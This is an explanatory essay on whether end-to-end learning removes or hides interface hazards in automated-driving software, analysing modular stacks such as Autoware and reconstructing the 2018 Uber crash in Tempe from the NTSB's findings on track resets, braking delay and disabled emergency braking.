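# Whether End-to-End Learning Removes or Hides Interface Hazards in Driving Software

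## Driving stacks, their interfaces and what counts as a hazard

Automated-driving software turns readings from a vehicle's sensors (cameras, radar, and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses) into steering, braking and acceleration. For most of the field's history, engineers built it as a modular stack, a chain of separate modules each developed to its own objective. The perception module detects objects around the car, the prediction module forecasts where they will go, the planning module chooses a path and the control module follows it. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, describe the modular stack as the dominant design for more than two decades. They date the turn away from it to 2024 and 2025, when neural networks trained on the whole driving task at once began to outperform it.

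A modular driving stack can be dangerous at the interfaces between modules even when every module works. Engineers disagree about whether training all the modules together removes that danger or only hides it. The central question in that disagreement is what passes from one module to the next.

### One pedestrian, module by module

Autoware is an open-source driving stack whose published design is detailed enough to trace how the software handles a single pedestrian. Suppose a car running Autoware approaches a crosswalk where a woman has stopped halfway across, looking at her phone.

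The first module is detection, which in Autoware's *Reference implementation* finds each object's pose (its position and heading), shape and class. It receives the woman as lidar points and a patch of camera image, and outputs a box labelled "pedestrian" that doesn't record her phone or the tilt of her head. In an archived design from TIER IV, the Japanese company that develops much of Autoware, detection ran on every new sensor reading without using earlier results. Such a detector can label her a pedestrian in one frame and a cyclist in the next without breaking any requirement.

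Tracking links the boxes from frame to frame, gives each object an ID and estimates its velocity, which requires comparing positions over time. TIER IV also derives acceleration and a better estimate of heading from this history. The tracker therefore stores the stack's history of each object, but it passes on only its current estimates.

The prediction module then forecasts paths. In an older version of Autoware, the *map based prediction* module gave a pedestrian moving along a crosswalk one path, towards the exit ahead of her. It could not infer which exit a stopped pedestrian intended to use, so it produced two paths, one to each side. A human driver would look at the pedestrian's phone and guess that she had not noticed the car, but the prediction module cannot use that clue because detection discarded it two steps earlier.

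The planner receives a short record for each object. Autoware's *Planning*, also from an older version, specifies an identifier, a probability that the object exists, possible classes with a probability for each, pose, velocity, acceleration and predicted paths. A similar list from Autoware adds the object's shape. The probabilities preserve some uncertainty, but neither list has a field for where a person is looking or for a hand waving the car on. The planner uses these records to compute a trajectory, perhaps one that stops short of the crosswalk, and control converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. Control receives no reason for the stop, so a slowdown for a pedestrian arrives in the same form as one for a speed limit.

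Engineers drop most of this on purpose. In *New perception architecture*, a discussion on the Open Robotics forum, Autoware developers debated whether the object message should also carry pieces of camera image and lidar data. According to one reply, an abstract object is enough if engineers trust the sensor programs to filter the raw data, with the remaining uncertainty expressed as error estimates and classification quality. If they want to combine the sensor data before identifying objects, the message needs the raw data too. In both designs, developers decide in advance what the planner will be able to respond to.

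### Loss, hazard and the safety of the whole

Safety engineers use "hazard" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that models a system as control loops. The STPA Handbook (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a loss as harm to something stakeholders value, such as a life, a vehicle or a mission. A hazard is a system state that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions in the system's surroundings. For the car at the crosswalk, one hazard is "the car does not keep a safe distance from a pedestrian". This state need not lead to a loss, because the woman may step back in time.

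The hazard is deliberately worded without mentioning any part of the car. Leveson and Thomas class "brake failure" as a possible cause of a hazard, and warn that analysts who list component faults as hazards tend to overlook less obvious causes. They also advise drawing the system boundary around whatever the designers have some control over, which here includes the distance to the woman but not her next step.

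Older methods of hazard analysis divide a system into components, estimate how likely each one is to fail, and combine the estimates. Leveson and Thomas point out that the result is accurate only if the components operate independently, behave the same alone as they do together, form no feedback loops, and interact in ways that an analyst can examine one pair at a time. Software-heavy systems usually don't meet these conditions, and they can have accidents in which no component fails.

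One of the handbook's examples concerns thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after touchdown but are dangerous in the air. Designers had programmed the software to block them until signals such as weight on the wheels and wheel speed indicated a landing. On a very wet runway the wheels hydroplaned, the signals did not appear, and the software kept the reversers locked while the aircraft ran off the end. This is a component-interaction accident, because the sensors, software and pilots each did what they were designed or trained to do, and the cause lay in how their actions combined.

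Leveson and Thomas conclude that safety is an emergent property, meaning that it arises from how parts fit together and no part has it alone. In their example, if every airline picked the best schedule for itself, too many flights might try to land in Chicago at five in the afternoon, even though no single schedule would be unsafe. Similarly, testing the detector alone cannot establish that the car will keep its distance from the woman.

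### Three kinds of interface hazard

An interface is the agreed content, format, timing and meaning of what one module passes to another, including the rules for when it is passed, reset or withheld. The planner's object record shows the content and format. Timing and meaning are harder to see on a diagram. Examples are how old a record may be and what must be true when the sender reports an existence probability of 0.5.

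An interface hazard arises from what the parts of a system pass, or fail to pass, to each other, even though each part works as specified. Strictly, "interface" describes the location of the cause, while the hazard itself is, for example, the car being too close to a pedestrian. Changing the architecture can therefore remove some of the causes, but the hazard remains for any car that shares a road with pedestrians.

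Some interface hazards come from information lost at the boundary. Leveson and Thomas report a flight simulator whose rudder pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals held up in real aircraft. The simulator's software did not reproduce the slight dip of the nose as an aircraft comes to a stop, so pilots kept braking longer and harder than necessary. At the crosswalk, a woman who has seen the car and a woman absorbed in her phone produce the same record, so a planner cannot treat them differently. Dmitri Dolgov, co-chief executive of the robotaxi company Waymo, said more generally in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for driving well.

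Others come from mismatched assumptions. A rental company in Washington State fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The device disabled cars travelling by ferry, and tow trucks had to drag them off. Autoware's tracker allows a similar mismatch. It accepts up to twelve streams of detections, and for each stream engineers declare which values the tracker can rely on (existence probability, size, class, orientation) and whether the stream may start a new track. Suppose only one detector picks the woman up in the dark, but an engineer barred it from starting tracks because another detector normally finds people first. The detector reports her and the tracker works as configured, but the planner never receives a track for her.

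The remaining kind of fault involves timing or memory. The Mars Polar Lander's software was meant to cut the descent engines when sensors in the legs detected touchdown, but unfolding the legs also triggered the sensors. Engineers had started the landing software early to even out the processor load, so it registered those false signals and shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface. In a driving stack, the comparable weak point is the tracker's history. If a change of label triggers a track reset, the tracker discards the object's past positions. A woman walking briskly then becomes a new object with no history, and the prediction software may treat her as standing still. Resets of this kind contributed to the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian. Designers guard against related faults. In Autoware, for example, when a detector's output stops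 briefly, an interpolator uses the tracker's output to keep the object in the list.

Two other sources of danger, component failure and a wrong specification inside one module, look similar to interface hazards from outside the car. A component fails when, for example, a lidar unit loses power and returns no points. A specification is wrong if, for example, the planner's requirements let it pass pedestrians at 50 km/h with half a metre to spare. Even with an accurate record of a pedestrian, the planner would follow its requirements and drive much too close to her.

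A rough test is to ask what engineers would have to change to fix the problem. Replacing the lidar unit fixes the failure, and requiring a larger passing distance fixes the bad specification without changing what the planner receives or sends. An interface hazard remains until engineers change the agreed interface between two modules. Some cases are harder to classify. The Mars loss, for example, could also count as a gap in the landing software's requirements, which did not cover the noise from the legs.

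### Joint training and three architectures

Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo, quoted in Understanding AI, points out that "end-to-end" describes a training strategy and leaves the architecture open, so an end-to-end system can still have modules. Training a neural network means measuring the error in its output, calculating how each of the network's adjustable numbers contributed to it, and adjusting those numbers to reduce it. In a modular stack, this calculation stops at the edge of each learned module. Training adjusts a detector's numbers so that its boxes match those in the training data, regardless of how the planner uses them. Joint training, or end-to-end training, trains all the learned parts together and uses errors in the driving output to adjust every part back to the sensor input, so a clumsy swerve can change how the network represents pedestrians.

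A stack can have learned components without being end-to-end. Alex Kendall, chief executive of the British company Wayve, said in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that established developers use deep learning for individual components but keep "a lot of hand interfaces" between them. The default stack in Autoware 2.0.0 fits that description. According to Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture*, many of the stack's detectors are neural networks, but the stack's rules are hand-written. Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems, also describes a modular stack. Its *Compound AI* (2025) describes perception, planning and actuation as "developed and refined independently", although it mentions end-to-end learning as an ingredient.

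A modular end-to-end model is jointly trained but keeps named internal modules. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the clearest public example. One module fuses camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions, and another, a vision-language model built with Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. Both feed a third, the "World Decoder", which predicts other road users' behaviour and generates the car's trajectory. The modules mainly exchange embeddings, which are long lists of numbers whose meaning is learned in training and not written down by engineers. The model also outputs objects and road elements in readable form, which Waymo uses to check the driving. General Motors has adopted a similar design. Agarwal's *Compound AI* (2026) describes end-to-end training in which the trajectory generator receives both embeddings and readable tracks and maps.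 Mobileye uses the term "compound AI" for a different architecture, so the term doesn't reliably identify a system's type.

A monolithic end-to-end model has no named modules between sensor input and driving output. Autoware describes such a model as a planned step beyond its current stack. It would have no traffic-light or lane detection, and that information would exist only implicitly in the network's features. Tesla and Wayve both present their systems as models of this kind. Nebot and Berrio Perez write that version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of rule-based code with a single network. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy (2025), said that the network no longer explicitly perceives vehicles or road boundaries. Engineers can still prompt it to output this information for debugging. Such intermediate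 outputs are readable results that a model produces besides its driving plan, and a model can have them without having modules.

This classification depends largely on what companies choose to publish. Understanding AI suggests that Tesla and Wayve understate their modularity for marketing reasons, and notes that Wayve's own diagram contains a "safety expert sub-system". Some vehicles will also run more than one architecture at once. At a September 2026 industry summit covered in Nikkei Business' *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), NVIDIA presented a design in which a classical stack and a reasoning model each propose a trajectory, and an arbitration layer, itself a new interface, picks between them.

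### The question and its two answers

Joint training may remove interface hazards from driving software, or the same interactions may continue inside the network, where no hazard analysis can identify them.

Tesla comes closest to the view that end-to-end learning removes interface hazards. Elluswamy (2026), in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, grants that boundaries between perception, prediction and planning are pleasant for developers, but argues that a car drives better if information flows continuously until the last decision, with none lost at a boundary.

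The second answer starts from the concern that people struggle to understand how a pure end-to-end system reaches its decisions. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) raises the same concern, although it dismisses the old stacks of specialised modules as "modular spaghetti". Because of this concern, Waymo adds a separate onboard validation layer that checks each proposed trajectory and can reject it. Waymo does not go as far as the full "hides" argument, which is that later parts of a network still depend on what earlier parts have encoded, that this internal interaction has no written specification, and that lost content, mismatched assumptions and faults of memory can all occur there too.

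## How a track reset and a braking delay contributed to the 2018 Tempe crash

Both sides of the debate accept that hand-written interfaces can be dangerous. The best-documented example is the crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. A Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across N. Mill Avenue. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) describes it as the first pedestrian death involving an autonomous vehicle.

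The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Uber gave investigators the car's logs and explained its software's rules, so readers can trace what the software computed at each step and why Uber wrote most of the rules.

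The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, with an operator behind the wheel whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. It was travelling at 71 km/h (44 mph) when its radar first detected Herzberg about 107 metres ahead, 5.6 seconds before impact. It slowed a little for a right turn on its route but never braked for her, and hit her at 63 km/h. The software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, though it would not have counted a wrong label as a failure. The investigators also found no broken part, and most of what went wrong followed from rules that worked as Uber had designed them.

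### How the software predicted movement

Uber's software combined lidar, radar and camera data to detect objects and classify them as vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists or "other" (unknown). It then used each object's goal and tracking history (its past positions) to predict its possible paths. The goal depended on the object's class. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane normally received the goal of following that lane.

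Whenever the system changed an object's class, it performed a track reset, which discarded the object's tracking history. The NTSB gives no reason for this rule. A likely reason is that a sudden change of class can mean the tracker has confused two objects, such as a parked car and a person stepping out from behind it, and a velocity computed from both would be wrong. Discarding the history is a reasonable precaution if classes rarely change.

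The software assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", because it had no basis for predicting where an unknown object was heading. It treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still use such a pedestrian's measured velocity to predict that they would cross, but only while it kept detecting them and labelling them a pedestrian.

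Under this last rule, the software could identify pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it would not give them the goal of crossing mid-block. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* wrongly reported that the software could recognise pedestrians only near a crosswalk. One passage by the NTSB suggests the same, but the agency's later analysis is more precise.

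### From first detection to emergency

The table follows the log from the first detection to the moment when the software recognised an emergency. Each entry holds until the next.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Tracking history | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | First detection | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | None | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | None | Static |
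| 3.9 | Vehicle, unchanged | In use | Along the left lane, beside the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Lost at every change | Static after a change, otherwise along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | None | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, unchanged | In use | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | None | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | None | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

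The software first lost information when lidar took over from radar. Radar had estimated Herzberg's speed 5.6 seconds before impact. When lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, the software treated her as a new object whose velocity it could not determine.

For the next three and a half seconds, the software switched between treating Herzberg as a static object in the left lane and as a vehicle or bicycle travelling along it. In both cases, it predicted that she would stay out of the car's way. She was in fact walking across the lane. She had just entered it 3.9 seconds before impact and was partly in the car's lane by 1.5 seconds before impact. The left lane was 4.1 metres wide, so she was moving sideways at roughly 1.7 metres per second. A continuous record of her positions would have shown that movement, but the software kept restarting the record.

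The reset doesn't explain everything. The label stayed at "bicycle" between 2.5 and 1.5 seconds before impact, so the software had about a second of history, during which Herzberg moved well over a metre sideways. It still predicted that the bicycle would continue along the left lane. The goal attached to the label seems to have outweighed the measured movement. This is an inference, since the NTSB cautions that path prediction drew on more factors than its timeline lists. But it suggests that keeping the history would not have been enough without also changing the goals.

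At 1.5 seconds the label changed to "other" again. The object was now partly in the car's lane, and the software planned to steer around it on the right. That would have worked for a stationary object, but Herzberg was walking from left to right, towards the same side. By 1.2 seconds the label had changed back to "bicycle", her predicted path lay in the car's lane, and the car could no longer steer around her as planned.

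### The one-second braking delay

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would require a deceleration above 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g) or a jerk above 5 m/s³. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, so the second limit governed how quickly the brakes could come on. In an emergency, the software withheld braking for one second, which was called action suppression. During that second, it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator had a chance to take over.

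Uber told investigators that it had introduced the delay because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The concern was reasonable. In *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Peter Ladkin (2019) pointed out that cars that brake hard where a human wouldn't are likely to be hit from behind. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. The NTSB doesn't report how many of these rear-end collisions followed sudden braking.

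After the one-second delay, the car braked as hard as both limits allowed if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually. It did not brake hard merely to make a crash less severe, because Uber relied on the operator as the main safeguard in an emergency.

These rules worked badly together. An emergency, by definition, needed more braking than the limits allowed, and the one-second delay increased the braking needed. The software could therefore use its full permitted braking after the delay only if the danger had eased, for instance because the other road user had moved away. If the danger was real and persisted, the software issued an alert and slowed the car gently.

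In the Tempe crash, action suppression began 1.2 seconds before impact and ended 0.2 seconds before it, when the alert sounded. The operator had been looking down towards the centre console, where her phone was streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before impact, took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before it, and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

The delay was supposed to give the operator time to intervene, but no alert sounded when it started. IEEE Spectrum reported that one did, which contradicts the log. Without an alert, even an attentive operator would have had to notice from the road alone that the car was not responding.

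### What earlier or harder braking could have achieved

The recorded speeds allow an estimate of how much each rule mattered. Suppose a car is travelling at a steady 20 m/s (72 km/h) on a dry, level road, and its brakes follow the software's commands exactly. With jerk capped at 5 m/s³, the car takes 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum deceleration of 7 m/s². In that time it loses ½ × 5 × 1.4² = 4.9 m/s and covers about 25.7 metres. From the remaining 15.1 m/s, it needs another 15.1² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 16.3 metres to stop.

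The total is 42 metres, which the car would cover in 2.1 seconds without braking. To stop before reaching Herzberg, it therefore had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before the time of impact. Allowing for the car's gentle slowdown before the turn moves this back by a tenth of a second or so. (The NTSB also mentions 2.1 seconds, but that is how long the Volvo would take to stop under full braking at 0.92 g.)

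At 2.1 seconds before impact, the software classified the object as a bicycle and predicted that it would continue along the left lane. Because the software predicted no conflict, neither the braking limits nor action suppression had come into play. The chance of a full stop within Uber's limits was lost because the prediction was wrong.

The car could have missed Herzberg without coming to a full stop. According to police calculations that Macrae cites, she needed to walk only another 2.1 feet (64 centimetres) to clear it. At her estimated pace of 1.7 metres per second, that would have taken about 0.4 seconds. Braking within Uber's limits would have delayed the car by that long if it had started 1.7 to 1.8 seconds before impact, but at that point the software was still predicting a bicycle in the left lane.

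In this simplified calculation, the car had 24 metres left when it recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact. The next table separates the effect of the delay from that of the jerk limit. Every row caps deceleration at 7 m/s² and assumes the software is allowed to brake even if it can't prevent the crash.

| Braking starts | Jerk limit | Speed on reaching Herzberg's position | Delay in arriving |
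|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s before impact | 5 m/s³ | 19.9 m/s | Almost none |
| 0.2 s before impact | None | 18.5 m/s | Almost none |
| 1.2 s before impact | 5 m/s³ | 15.8 m/s | 0.1 s |
| 1.2 s before impact | 20 m/s³ | 10.6 m/s | 0.3 s |
| 1.2 s before impact | None | 8.0 m/s | 0.5 s |

Removing only the delay lowers the impact speed by about 4 m/s, and removing only the jerk limit lowers it by about 1.4 m/s. Removing both lowers it by almost 12 m/s, far more than the sum of the two separate reductions. With the delay in place, the car has hardly any time left to brake, so how fast the brakes come on makes little difference. Without the delay, the jerk limit uses up most of the 1.2 seconds. In the last row, the car arrives half a second late, which might have given Herzberg just enough time to walk clear.

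The deceleration cap mattered too. At the 0.92 g that police measured for this car and road, a car at 20 m/s stops in about 22 metres. In theory, full braking at the moment of recognition would have stopped the car just short of the pedestrian. Real brakes take a fraction of a second to build up force, so a slow impact or a near miss is more realistic. But Uber's rules did not allow this braking, because the software did not brake hard for a crash it could not prevent.

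### Volvo's own emergency braking

The third interface in the Tempe crash was between Uber's software and the car. The Volvo came with a factory-installed emergency braking system called City Safety, which could detect pedestrians and bicyclists but switched off automatically whenever Uber's software was driving.

Uber and Volvo gave the NTSB two reasons for disabling City Safety. Its radar and the radar in Uber's system used the same frequencies and could misinterpret each other's signals. The brake module also had no rule for which command took priority if City Safety and Uber's software both sent it braking commands.

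Ladkin considered it defensible to turn off one of the two safety systems. Engineers who leave both running have to check every way the two systems might interact, which he said could be "a monster task". He also recognised that the remaining system will handle some situations worse than the one that is off.

Volvo estimated how its City Safety braking system would have performed at Tempe, had it been active, by simulating 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. In 17 of them, City Safety avoided the collision by slowing the car enough for her to walk past. In the other three, it cut the impact speed to below 10 mph (16 km/h). Volvo was assessing its own product, however, and assumed perfect sensors. The car was also travelling slightly above 43 mph, the highest speed at which City Safety was supposed to handle pedestrians.

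Independent testing gives the result some support. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove the same model at the same speed towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

City Safety would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. It would have had little more time than Uber's software, but it could have braked hard. This agrees with the calculation above that the braking rules still mattered that late. The NTSB concluded that Uber's software was in some respects worse at avoiding collisions than the system it had replaced.

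### The fixes

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h). By then, its software kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed and could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing mid-block. Uber had also tried shorter action-suppression delays before removing the delay, raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³, and allowed emergency braking even when it could only make a crash less severe. It had moved its radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on priorities for competing brake commands, so that Volvo's City Safety system could stay on.

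The earlier test for an interface hazard depends on what engineers have to change to fix the problem, so it can be applied to these changes. The track reset was an interface hazard because keeping the history changed what the prediction software received about a relabelled object. Action suppression was also one, because the fix changed when a braking plan could reach the brakes. The missing priority between Uber's software and City Safety was a third. But the missing goal for people crossing mid-block was a wrong specification, because Uber could add it inside the prediction software without changing what any other part sent. This wrong specification made the interface hazards more dangerous.

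Uber then reran the crash in simulation with software from September 2018. The new version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact, which prevented the collision. The simulation doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the history, because the new software also classified her as a pedestrian, which the old software never did. It contained other changes too, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report from the same investigation.

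The evidence that action suppression was unnecessary is similarly limited. Uber said that removing it had not led to more false alarms, but its cars were driving at 25 mph or less at the time. In Tempe they had driven at up to 45 mph, and a false alarm is more dangerous at higher speeds.

### The official cause

The NTSB named the operator's inattention, rather than the software, as the probable cause of the crash. Her phone had distracted her from watching the road and the driving system. While the car was moving, she looked down towards the console 34 percent of the time. The investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

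The NTSB listed several contributing factors, including Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, its ineffective oversight of operators, and its lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people to pay less attention to a machine that rarely fails. It attributed all three to Uber's poor safety culture. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and supervisors rarely reviewed the video from the cameras facing the driver's seat. The NTSB also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transportation department's weak oversight of testing.

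This verdict is compatible with treating the crash as a case of interface hazards. The software's rules kept the car from braking, and failures by the operator and her employer meant that nobody made up for it. The agency also found that Uber had not adequately managed the known limits of its software, including its inability to classify Herzberg and predict her path, and that the restriction on emergency braking had increased the risk of testing on public roads. Still, the crash can't show that these interfaces would have led to a death under proper supervision.

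The NTSB recommended that Uber finish setting up a formal safety management system. Another developer has since bought Uber's self-driving division, and the NTSB's page *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* lists the recommendation as closed in April 2024.

### Whether analysis could have named the hazards beforehand

Ladkin thought that any hazard identification process would have found the object categories inappropriate, because pedestrians are a well-known group of vulnerable road users and some of them cross away from crossings. He thought a decent process would also have caught the practice of recalculating an object's path from zero after each change of class. He was writing from a press article before the final report came out, and he believed the software had no category for pedestrians away from a crossing. The gap was actually in the goals, but his argument applies equally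 well to those, because anyone who listed the people a car might meet and where they might walk would soon have thought of someone crossing mid-block.

Uber trained its operators to deal with jaywalkers, but a different part of the company had left jaywalkers out of the software. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them, and Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, called the crash "predictable and avoidable", noting that over 70 percent of pedestrian deaths occur between intersections.

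Two other engineers on the mailing list, in posts titled *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, questioned whether avoiding a collision should depend on classification at all. Driscoll (2019) suggested that for now only two classes matter, things the car must not hit and things it can hit safely, such as blowing snow or a plastic bag. Bishop (2019) proposed a simple system that would measure an object's distance and movement with radar and infrared, extrapolate its position, and react if a collision was possible.

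A system like Bishop's would probably have responded to Herzberg, who was moving steadily towards the car's lane. But it would also respond to people who walk towards the kerb and stop there, and false alarms of this kind led Uber to delay braking. Class labels help to distinguish such cases. The safer design would probably use labels to refine a prediction but keep the measured movement when a label changes, which is close to what Uber did after the crash.

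All this is easier to see in hindsight. The track reset does little harm if labels are stable, the missing goal matters less if the software keeps recognising a person as a pedestrian, and action suppression does little harm if a collision warning comes early enough. An analyst would have had to consider unstable labels, missing goals and late braking together, among many other rules in the same software. That is hard but feasible. The NTSB pointed out that classification errors were to be expected in experimental software, and analysts using a structured method such as STPA examine what happens when a controller acts on wrong information.

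Uber was poorly organised to ask such questions. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* found that its self-driving division had a technical system safety team, but no separate operational safety division, safety manager or formal safety plan. Macrae adds that new software could go onto public roads without passing a defined set of track tests or meeting formal safety requirements. An internal audit recommended including risk management in every phase of operations and adding an independent automatic braking system, but only after the crash.

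People may therefore overlook a hazard even when they could identify it. Uber's engineers could read the reset rule and state it in a sentence, which they could not do with a dependency learned in joint training, but this helps only if someone examines how the rule interacts with others. Some people at Uber may have begun to do this, since the NTSB notes that the company had planned some technical and operational changes before the crash, though it does not specify which. The track reset and the braking delay were both still in use on 18 March.

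## The argument that joint training removes interface hazards

After the Tempe crash, Uber repaired its software one rule at a time. Proponents of end-to-end learning doubt that such repairs can ever be complete, because any interface engineers write will leave out something that matters on some road. They would rather let training determine what one part of the software passes to the next.

### The argument and its proponents

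The argument has four steps:

1. Interfaces that engineers choose by hand discard information that driving needs.
2. Modules that engineers tune to separate objectives make errors that compound along the chain.
3. Joint training lets the error in the driving itself decide what each part passes on.
4. An interface hazard comes from what an interface drops, garbles or delays, so it disappears along with the interface.

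In a 2025 talk, Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy criticized hand-chosen interfaces, calling the one between perception and planning "very ill-defined" and potentially "very lossy". He was particularly concerned about uncertainty, which engineers find hard to pass down a chain of modules. If a detector can't distinguish a person from a litter bin, the planner should receive a measure of that uncertainty. He also raised timing, which matters because a car has to react within a fraction of a second. A single network takes a predictable time to run, whereas the running time of software with many branches varies.

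Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov makes a similar point about individual objects, telling Understanding AI that "there's a lot of richness that is very hard to engineer." Waymo's model instead learns an embedding for each object. The article's author suspects that the method resembles one in a 2024 Waymo research paper, where a pedestrian's embedding might encode the position of the head, arms and legs. With such an embedding, the bowed head of the woman looking at her phone on the crosswalk could affect the plan even though no engineer had listed it.

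Alex Kendall of Wayve objects to hand engineering more generally. In an interview quoted by Understanding AI, he described the older method as splitting the driving task into many parts and engineering most of them by hand. Wayve trains one model for the whole task and argues that this model adapts more easily to new cities.

The complaint that modules are trained for separate objectives comes mostly from researchers. In *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2023), a survey of more than 270 papers, Chen, Wu and colleagues point out that engineers tune detectors for mean average precision, while planning aims at safety and comfort. Mean average precision measures how well detected boxes match labelled ones, and it gives a missed pedestrian on the far pavement the same weight as one stepping off the kerb ahead. Errors from each module can compound in the next.

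Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes a post in which Elluswamy describes the remedy: "The gradients flow all the way from controls to sensor inputs". A gradient measures how much each adjustable number in a network contributed to an error.

None of the three executives explicitly states the fourth step in these remarks. They argue that jointly trained cars drive better and adapt faster. The conclusion about hazards follows only if "better" includes the rare situations in which interfaces fail.

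### How the driving error reaches perception

Perception is a function f that turns sensor data x into a message z, and the planner is a function g that turns z into an action a.

In a modular stack, engineers first adjust f to minimise the average difference between f(x) and human-drawn labels. They then fix f and adjust g to minimise the average difference between g(z) and good driving. In joint training, they adjust f and g together to minimise only the average difference between g(f(x)) and good driving.

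The calculation behind joint training multiplies three effects:

effect of f's numbers on the driving error = (effect of f's numbers on z) × (effect of z on a) × (effect of a on the driving error)

Modular training of f uses only the first of these, together with the labels. Suppose a car brakes late for a man half hidden behind a van. If the detector drew a box around him that matches the label, modular training has no error to correct in f. Joint training strengthens the features that would have made the planner brake sooner, such as a visible foot pointing towards the road.

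Few models minimise the driving error alone. The model that Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *UniTeD*, describe is typical. Its total loss (the quantity that training reduces) is a weighted sum:

total loss = λ₁ × detection loss + λ₂ × motion loss + λ₃ × map loss + λ₄ × planning loss

Engineers choose the weights λ. If λ₄ is much smaller than λ₁, the network mostly learns to represent what is useful for detection, much as it would in a modular stack. In most published models, therefore, both the driving error and labels that people chose influence what the parts pass on.

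### Information that no planner can recover

A better planner can't make up for a poor interface, as an example with two pedestrians shows. In the current frame, each is 2 metres to the left of the car's lane. The first was 3.5 metres from the lane a second ago, so she is walking towards it and will be half a metre from it in another second. The second has just crossed the lane and is walking away. He was half a metre from it a second ago and will be 3.5 metres from it in another second.

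If the interface passes only a class and a present position, as it did in Tempe just after a track reset, both people produce the message "pedestrian, 2 metres left". A planner's output depends only on its input, so even a larger planner, or one with more training, must respond to both people in the same way, although the car should slow for her and can drive on past him.

If the two cases are equally common, a planner that always slows is wrong half the time, and so is one that always drives on. Training can produce a planner that is wrong in both cases. If human drivers slowed at 4 m/s² for the woman and not at all for the man, a planner trained to minimise squared error does best by slowing at 2 m/s² for both, which is too little for her and unnecessary for him. Zhao and colleagues describe this tendency towards average or majority behaviour as a general weakness of models trained to match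 one recorded answer.

The same reasoning applies to any interface. A planner that receives all of x can always compute z first, so the best planner working from z cannot do better on average than the best planner working from x. The two do equally well only if z keeps every distinction that changes the right action.

Joint training can restore the distinction. Correcting the error for the woman requires more braking after this message, and correcting the error for the man requires less. If z is fixed, the two corrections cancel out. If training can also change f, it can reduce both errors by making f produce different messages for the two people, based on their direction of travel. This works only if x contains earlier frames. A network that receives a single image can use clues such as the way a person is facing, but otherwise it has the same problem as the planner.

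The example shows that one interface loses information, and an engineer could respond by adding velocity to the message. Autoware's object record already includes velocity, and Uber made a similar fix after the crash. Dolgov would answer that velocity is only the first of many things the message needs, and that nobody can list them all. That claim is about roads and people, so it needs evidence from driving.

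### UniAD's ablations

The best-known early evidence comes from UniAD, a modular end-to-end model that Hu, Yang and colleagues designed primarily for planning (*Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, 2023). A 2026 survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, calls UniAD a conceptual turning point for the field.

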